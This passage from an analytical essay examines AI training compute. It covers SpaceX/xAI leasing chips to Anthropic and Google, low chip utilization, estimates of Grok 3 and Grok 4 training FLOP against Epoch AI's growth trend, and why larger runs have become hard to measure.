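These problems don't justify the claim in Constantin's article that SpaceX couldn't make the site work for its own models. xAI had trained both Grok 3 and Grok 4 there. The attempt to make the site part of a larger system is what failed.

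The same defects would have mattered much less to Anthropic if it wanted the chips mainly to serve customers. Each copy of a finished model can answer requests on its own small group of servers, so it makes little difference if another group has different chips or is 10 miles away. Alderson reports that the extra capacity let Anthropic lift its limits on subscribers at busy times, which suggests that it used at least some of the chips this way.

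The other explanation is that renting out the chips paid better than training on them. If the fee covers 220,000 chips, Anthropic pays about $7.80 per chip-hour, and if it covers 325,000, about $5.30. Epoch AI assumed $2 when it estimated the cost of training Grok 4. At Anthropic's rates, SpaceX would have given up $1.1 to $1.7 billion in rent by using 216 million chip-hours, the base case for Grok 3's pretraining, on SpaceX's own model.

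Social Media Today reports that xAI, which by then included X, had $3.2 billion in revenue in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Anthropic's annual payments alone would be nearly five times that revenue. A few weeks after the Anthropic deal, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month to lease another 110,000 chips. Alderson calculated that the two leases would pay back the roughly $40 billion cost of building the data centers in about 18 months, before operating costs and depreciation.

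Alderson also considered less flattering motives. SpaceX was about to go public and wanted to show high revenue, Google already owned part of SpaceX, and Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI and may have wanted to help OpenAI's strongest competitor. Demand for Grok was probably lower than the company had built for, which would have left chips idle anyway.

The technical and financial explanations are compatible, since a company with 11% chip utilization has more to gain from renting its chips to someone who can use them better. The technical problems help explain why SpaceX gave up its oldest site first, and the rental price explains why it kept renting out more. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of SpaceX's income came from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. Musk warned his engineers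 that he would fire people for wasting chips, and that renting the chips out might be more profitable than developing new AI.

### Chips owned, compute used and capability gained

Musk promoted Grok 3 and Grok 4 largely by the size of the cluster used to train them. xAI's later history shows that the number of chips is a poor indicator of training compute or model quality.

The number of chips kept growing quickly. In September 2026, SpaceXAI planned to install another 660,000 before the end of the year, for a total of nearly 1.44 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). That implies it already had about 780,000. It was also building a 1.2 GW power plant to run them all, four times the 300 MW that SemiAnalysis gives for the original Colossus.

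Far fewer of those chips were available for training Grok. If both leases were running in full by September, Anthropic and Google had 330,000 to 435,000 of the 780,000, or roughly half. SpaceXAI also needed the rest to answer users' questions and run experiments. An estimate of a training run based on the number of chips SpaceXAI owned would therefore be too high by at least a factor of two, even before accounting for utilization.

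A fall in utilization can cancel most of the remaining growth. xAI used 100,000 chips in Grok 3's pretraining run at the end of 2024 and had about 500,000 in total by the spring of 2026. If MFU fell from 40% to 11% over that period, useful arithmetic per second grew only 1.4-fold, not counting the higher speed of newer chips. If MFU was around 11% all along, useful arithmetic grew fivefold, but Grok 3's training run was then much smaller than most people think.

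Capability did not rise in step with the number of chips or parameters. Grok 4.6 improved on Grok 4.5 at the same size, and both had half as many parameters as Grok 4. Other developers also got more capability from fewer parameters. According to 新智元, the Chinese model GLM-5.4, made by Zhipu, passes each token through some of its layers several times. It has 750 billion parameters but reportedly performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. Reusing layers adds computation per token, so the usual formula based on parameter count would underestimate the model's training compute.

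This makes it hard to predict much about Grok 5 from its announced 6 trillion parameters. SpaceXAI hasn't disclosed the model's active parameters, training tokens or training compute. If Grok 5 turns out to be much better than its rivals, its larger size could be the reason, but so could the new software, SpaceX's engineering data or better reinforcement learning.

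## Where Grok 3 and Grok 4 stand in the growth of frontier training compute

xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 used the most training compute of any 2025 models for which outsiders have usable estimates. They are also the main evidence that training compute kept growing as fast after GPT-4 as before it.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 3

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, 23 months later. Dividing one compute estimate by the other and raising the result to the power 12/23 gives the growth per year. With Epoch AI's two estimates:

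(4.6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.1 × 10²⁵)^(12/23) ≈ 5.0

| Basis of the Grok 3 estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | 5.0 times |
| Musk's "10X" and the usual MFU of 40% | 3 × 10²⁶ | 14 | 4.0 times |
| The MFU of 11% reported in 2026 | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 | 2.1 times |

The last row is closer to a lower limit than to a competing estimate, because it applies a 2026 figure to a training run that ended in January 2025.

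GPT-4's compute is uncertain too. If its estimate could be off by a factor of two and the middle estimate for Grok 3 by a factor of 1.8, and the errors are independent, training compute grew by a factor of between 2.5 and 6.4 a year.

Release dates also make growth look faster than it was. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and held it back for seven months, while xAI released Grok 3 about six weeks after pretraining ended. Training of the two models ended 29 months apart, and using that interval lowers the three rates to 3.6, 3.0 and 1.8 times a year. Epoch AI's long-run trend uses publication dates, though, so the rates in the table are the right comparison for it.

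### How much the trend depends on Grok

In 2024, Epoch AI recommended summarizing recent growth in training compute as 4 to 5 times a year. It had found similar rates for notable models, frontier models, language models and the top models of leading companies. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, gives a rate of 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

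If training compute had grown 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-4, it would have reached between 3.0 × 10²⁶ and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025. The two main estimates for Grok 3 happen to fall at the two ends of this range. Epoch AI had settled on the growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year before Grok 3 existed, so Grok 3 was a fair test of it. Unless xAI's utilization was very poor, Grok 3's training compute was consistent with that rate.

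The long-run growth rate hardly depends on Grok. Epoch AI calculates it from models that were among the five largest of their time, and found no significant difference in the slope when it used the top 10 or 15 instead. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 models are spread evenly over five and a half years and the fitted line grows fivefold a year. Reducing the last model's compute from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the fitted rate to about 4.7 times a year, and reducing the last two models' compute in the same proportion lowers it to about 4.5.

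The claim that the largest training runs were still keeping up with the trend in 2025 does depend on Grok. Without xAI's models, the largest run from that year with a compute figure in Epoch AI's list is Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That implies growth of 2.5 times a year since GPT-4, but Epoch AI labels the estimate "speculative". The next largest is GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only three times GPT-4's compute and implies growth of 1.8 times a year.

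The GPT-4.5 figure is probably too low. Epoch AI seems to have inferred it from benchmark scores. The list gives Grok 3 seven times as much compute as GPT-4.5, although the two models score almost the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

OpenAI's own staff described a bigger increase in compute. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying they had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. Tootoonchian said the team was aiming for "another 10x jump". In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow takes it as established that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, which would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

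Epoch AI later used a round figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining. At $2 per H100-hour and an MFU of 40%, that buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a footnote to the same article, Epoch guessed that GPT-4.5 had cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which it put at about $500 million. That amount would buy more than twice as much compute.

If GPT-4.5 took 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and Grok 3 took 3 × 10²⁶, Grok 3 used 1.4 times as much compute. With the same figure for GPT-4.5, Grok 3 was the smaller run if xAI's MFU was below about 27%. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3.

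The record is also subject to a selection effect, because the highest estimate sets it and an overestimate is more likely to be the highest than an underestimate. Since the Grok 4 estimate builds on the Grok 3 one, a wrong assumption about xAI's chips would affect both of the top points.

### A record that has stood since July 2025

Grok 4 was the largest known training run when the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened its question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* in September 2025. Forecasters estimated the chance that a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Grok 4's estimated total, would be published before June 2027.

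A year later, Epoch AI's overview page, which mentions a dataset that Epoch launched on 9 September 2026, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But some of that page is out of date. It lists an Anthropic and Amazon site with the computing power of 700,000 H100s as the largest known data center, whereas the November dashboard lists Colossus 2, with 1.5 million. The Grok 4 entry could be out of date too, but the dashboard doesn't list a larger run.

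On the old trend, the largest training run should have grown by a factor of seven to ten in the 17 months since Grok 4, to between 3.6 and 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would take the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.6 million H100s for 90 days at 40% MFU. Either a developer has trained a model at that scale and outsiders can't tell, or none has, because growth slowed or the chips went to other work.

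### Signs of a slowdown

The best evidence that growth slowed comes from OpenAI's models. Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT generation used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute to continue that pattern. Epoch AI concluded in an article that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the article gave no figure for either model.

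According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most 1.6 times a year. Compute grew faster among the most compute-intensive models, but these were often not the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming its rivals.

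Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning methods offered a cheaper way to improve models. In its rough example, a developer spending $2 million on later training could use these methods to cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and still get the same performance. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and training tasks, and OpenAI faced competitive pressure to release something soon.

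The slowdown in training compute growth looks like a result of how developers chose to spend money, not a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since Colossus opened, doubling every seven months. Training runs have also grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Together, these rates multiply to about 4.6-fold growth a year, so developers could have stayed close to the old trend by using their largest sites for single runs.

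Epoch AI thinks training runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the largest ones to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. But that limit can't explain a record set by a model whose pretraining probably took three to four and a half months.

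### Where the rest of the compute went

A developer's total compute can grow quickly even if its largest training run doesn't. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI used more of its compute for research and development than for serving users in 2024, and split it about evenly in 2025.

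Only a small part of the research budget goes to the final runs that produce released models. The table combines Denain and Wu's estimates with Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's 2025 research spending and Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, which come from press reports.

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Compute for serving users | Final runs as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
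| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | less than for research | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | about as much | unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | unknown |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | not given | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | not given | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

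If OpenAI had kept the same 9.6% share in 2025, it would have spent about $860 million on final runs, enough for 430 million H100-hours at $2 each. At an MFU of 40%, those hours would provide 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for all of that year's models together. OpenAI could therefore have quadrupled its computing power in 2025 without any single run using more compute than Grok 4.

The same argument works less well for 2026. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year. If half goes to research and 9.6% of that half to final runs, the budget for final runs is $2.4 billion, or 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the same assumptions. If half of those chip-hours go to reinforcement learning, at a fifth of pretraining's utilization, the total is still about 10²⁷ FLOP. One model would need only half of that to match Grok 4. But the share for final runs may have fallen, and OpenAI may have spread the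 money over many models.

These figures also help explain how xAI came to hold the record. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI had the least compute of the five leading American developers, equivalent to 615,000 H100s, or about a third of OpenAI's total. It still held the record because it concentrated its chips on one model. Denain and Wu suggest that a latecomer might do this because it can copy what already works elsewhere, so it needs fewer experiments and can put more of its budget into the final run. Their data on three companies are inconclusive, since MiniMax fits this explanation and Z.ai doesn't.

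### Runs that outsiders can't measure

A model can hold the record for training compute only if someone can estimate its compute, which has become very difficult for the leading closed models. Epoch AI's 2025 list includes o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP but gives no compute estimates for them. Their developers hadn't disclosed enough about hardware or model size, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to the compute of newer models and reasoning models.

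Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) states in a footnote that the institute has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, around the time Grok 3 came out. The 5-times-a-year figure on the November dashboard may therefore describe growth up to 2025 well, but it is weak evidence that growth continued at that rate through 2026.

Some later models may already have matched or passed Grok. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were sized for pretraining with 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute (2.1 to 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP), plus additional compute for reinforcement learning. This guess is based on the clusters that developers had in 2024, not on disclosures by Google or Anthropic, so it shows little more than that runs of this size were feasible.

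Forecasts of how many models would reach this scale are also limited by missing compute estimates. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The forecast covers only models whose compute can be estimated. Even in 2023, compute could be estimated for only 44 of the 70 notable base models.

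The shift towards reasoning methods and experiments seems enough to explain why no training run clearly overtook Grok 4's in 2025. For 2026, a lack of disclosure is a more convincing explanation. Budgets had grown so much that even a small share would pay for a larger run, and Epoch AI had argued that developers couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning cheaply for much more than a year. By then, reinforcement learning would make up so much of the total training compute that tripling it would cost nearly as much as tripling the whole run. Grok 4 is the largest training run whose developer disclosed enough for an estimate, but it is probably no longer the largest in the world.

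### What to count after reinforcement learning

GPT-4 and Grok 4 appear on the same chart, but their totals don't measure quite the same thing. GPT-4's total is almost all pretraining, while Grok 4's includes a large amount of reinforcement learning. How fast compute grew in the 28 months between their releases depends on how one counts that second stage:

| What the Grok 4 figure includes | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
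|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 times |
| Both stages, if xAI meant equal chip time | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 times |
| Epoch AI's total | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 times |
| Both stages, if xAI meant equal FLOP | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 times |

The choice matters more for the step from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which shows no growth at all if only pretraining counts.

No single compute total measures both the resources used in training and their effect on the model. A chart in FLOP understates the chip time reinforcement learning takes, because it runs at low utilization, and the scaling laws don't cover its benefits. A chart showing pretraining FLOP and reinforcement learning chip-hours on separate lines would be easier to interpret, but developers would have to publish both figures.

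Synthetic data makes the boundary even harder to draw. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a model trained on text from a larger model should include the compute used to train the larger one. Including that compute would count the same run several times if the large model generated text for several small ones, but leaving it out understates the compute a developer starting from nothing would need.

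In its projections, Epoch AI counts a model and a later version trained from it as a single entry, as with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. It is still unclear whether Grok 4 was trained from Grok 3's pretrained model. If it was, the two highest points on the chart include the same pretraining run.
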